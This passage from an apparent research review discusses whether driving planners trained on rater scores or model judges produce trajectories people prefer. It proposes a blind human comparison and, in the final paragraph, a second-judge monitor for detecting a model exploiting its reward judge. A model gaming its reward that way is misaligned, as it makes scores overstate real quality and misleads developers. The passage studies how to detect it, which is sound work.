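There seems to be no study in which new raters judged a planner's trajectories before and after it trained on RFS or on a model judge, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the new trajectories. Rowe and colleagues and Lu and colleagues report higher scores, but they scored their planners with Waymo's existing ratings. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, who trained their planner on a VLM's choices, also report higher scores based on those ratings.

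The closest evidence comes from Sun, Zheng and colleagues, who had annotators look for added threats in three planners' trajectories. Their rebuilt version of Poutine did worst, but the planners differed in many ways, so the reward can't be singled out as the cause. Outside WOD-E2E, Ren and colleagues trained a planner directly on a frozen scorer and tested it on a measure other than its reward. Its success rate in simulation rose, so optimising a proxy doesn't always make a planner worse. Evidence from real cars is scarcer still, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists limited real-vehicle evaluation among the main difficulties in judging such planners.

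The missing experiment, a blind comparison of a planner's trajectories from before and after training, would be fairly cheap to run. *ReactDrive* (2026), which introduces a model that generates driving videos, includes a study that could serve as a template. Thirty-four raters each received 20 randomly chosen pairs of videos, placed left and right at random, without knowing which model had made which. They completed 623 comparisons over 50 scenes. If the comparisons were independent, 623 would be enough to detect a preference of 56% to 44%. But several raters would see the same scenes, so their judgments would not be fully independent, and it would be better to use all 100 of DIAL's held-out scenes, or more.

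Developers could also monitor training with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models. Every 20 training steps, the judge used as the reward and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same outputs. If the first judge's scores rise faster than the second's, the model is probably learning to exploit the first. For a planner trained on RFS, the second measure could be a collision check at every time step, which would catch the plan that swerves into the truck at 4 seconds. A second VLM would be less useful if it misjudged distances in the same way as the first, because both would overrate the same trajectories.
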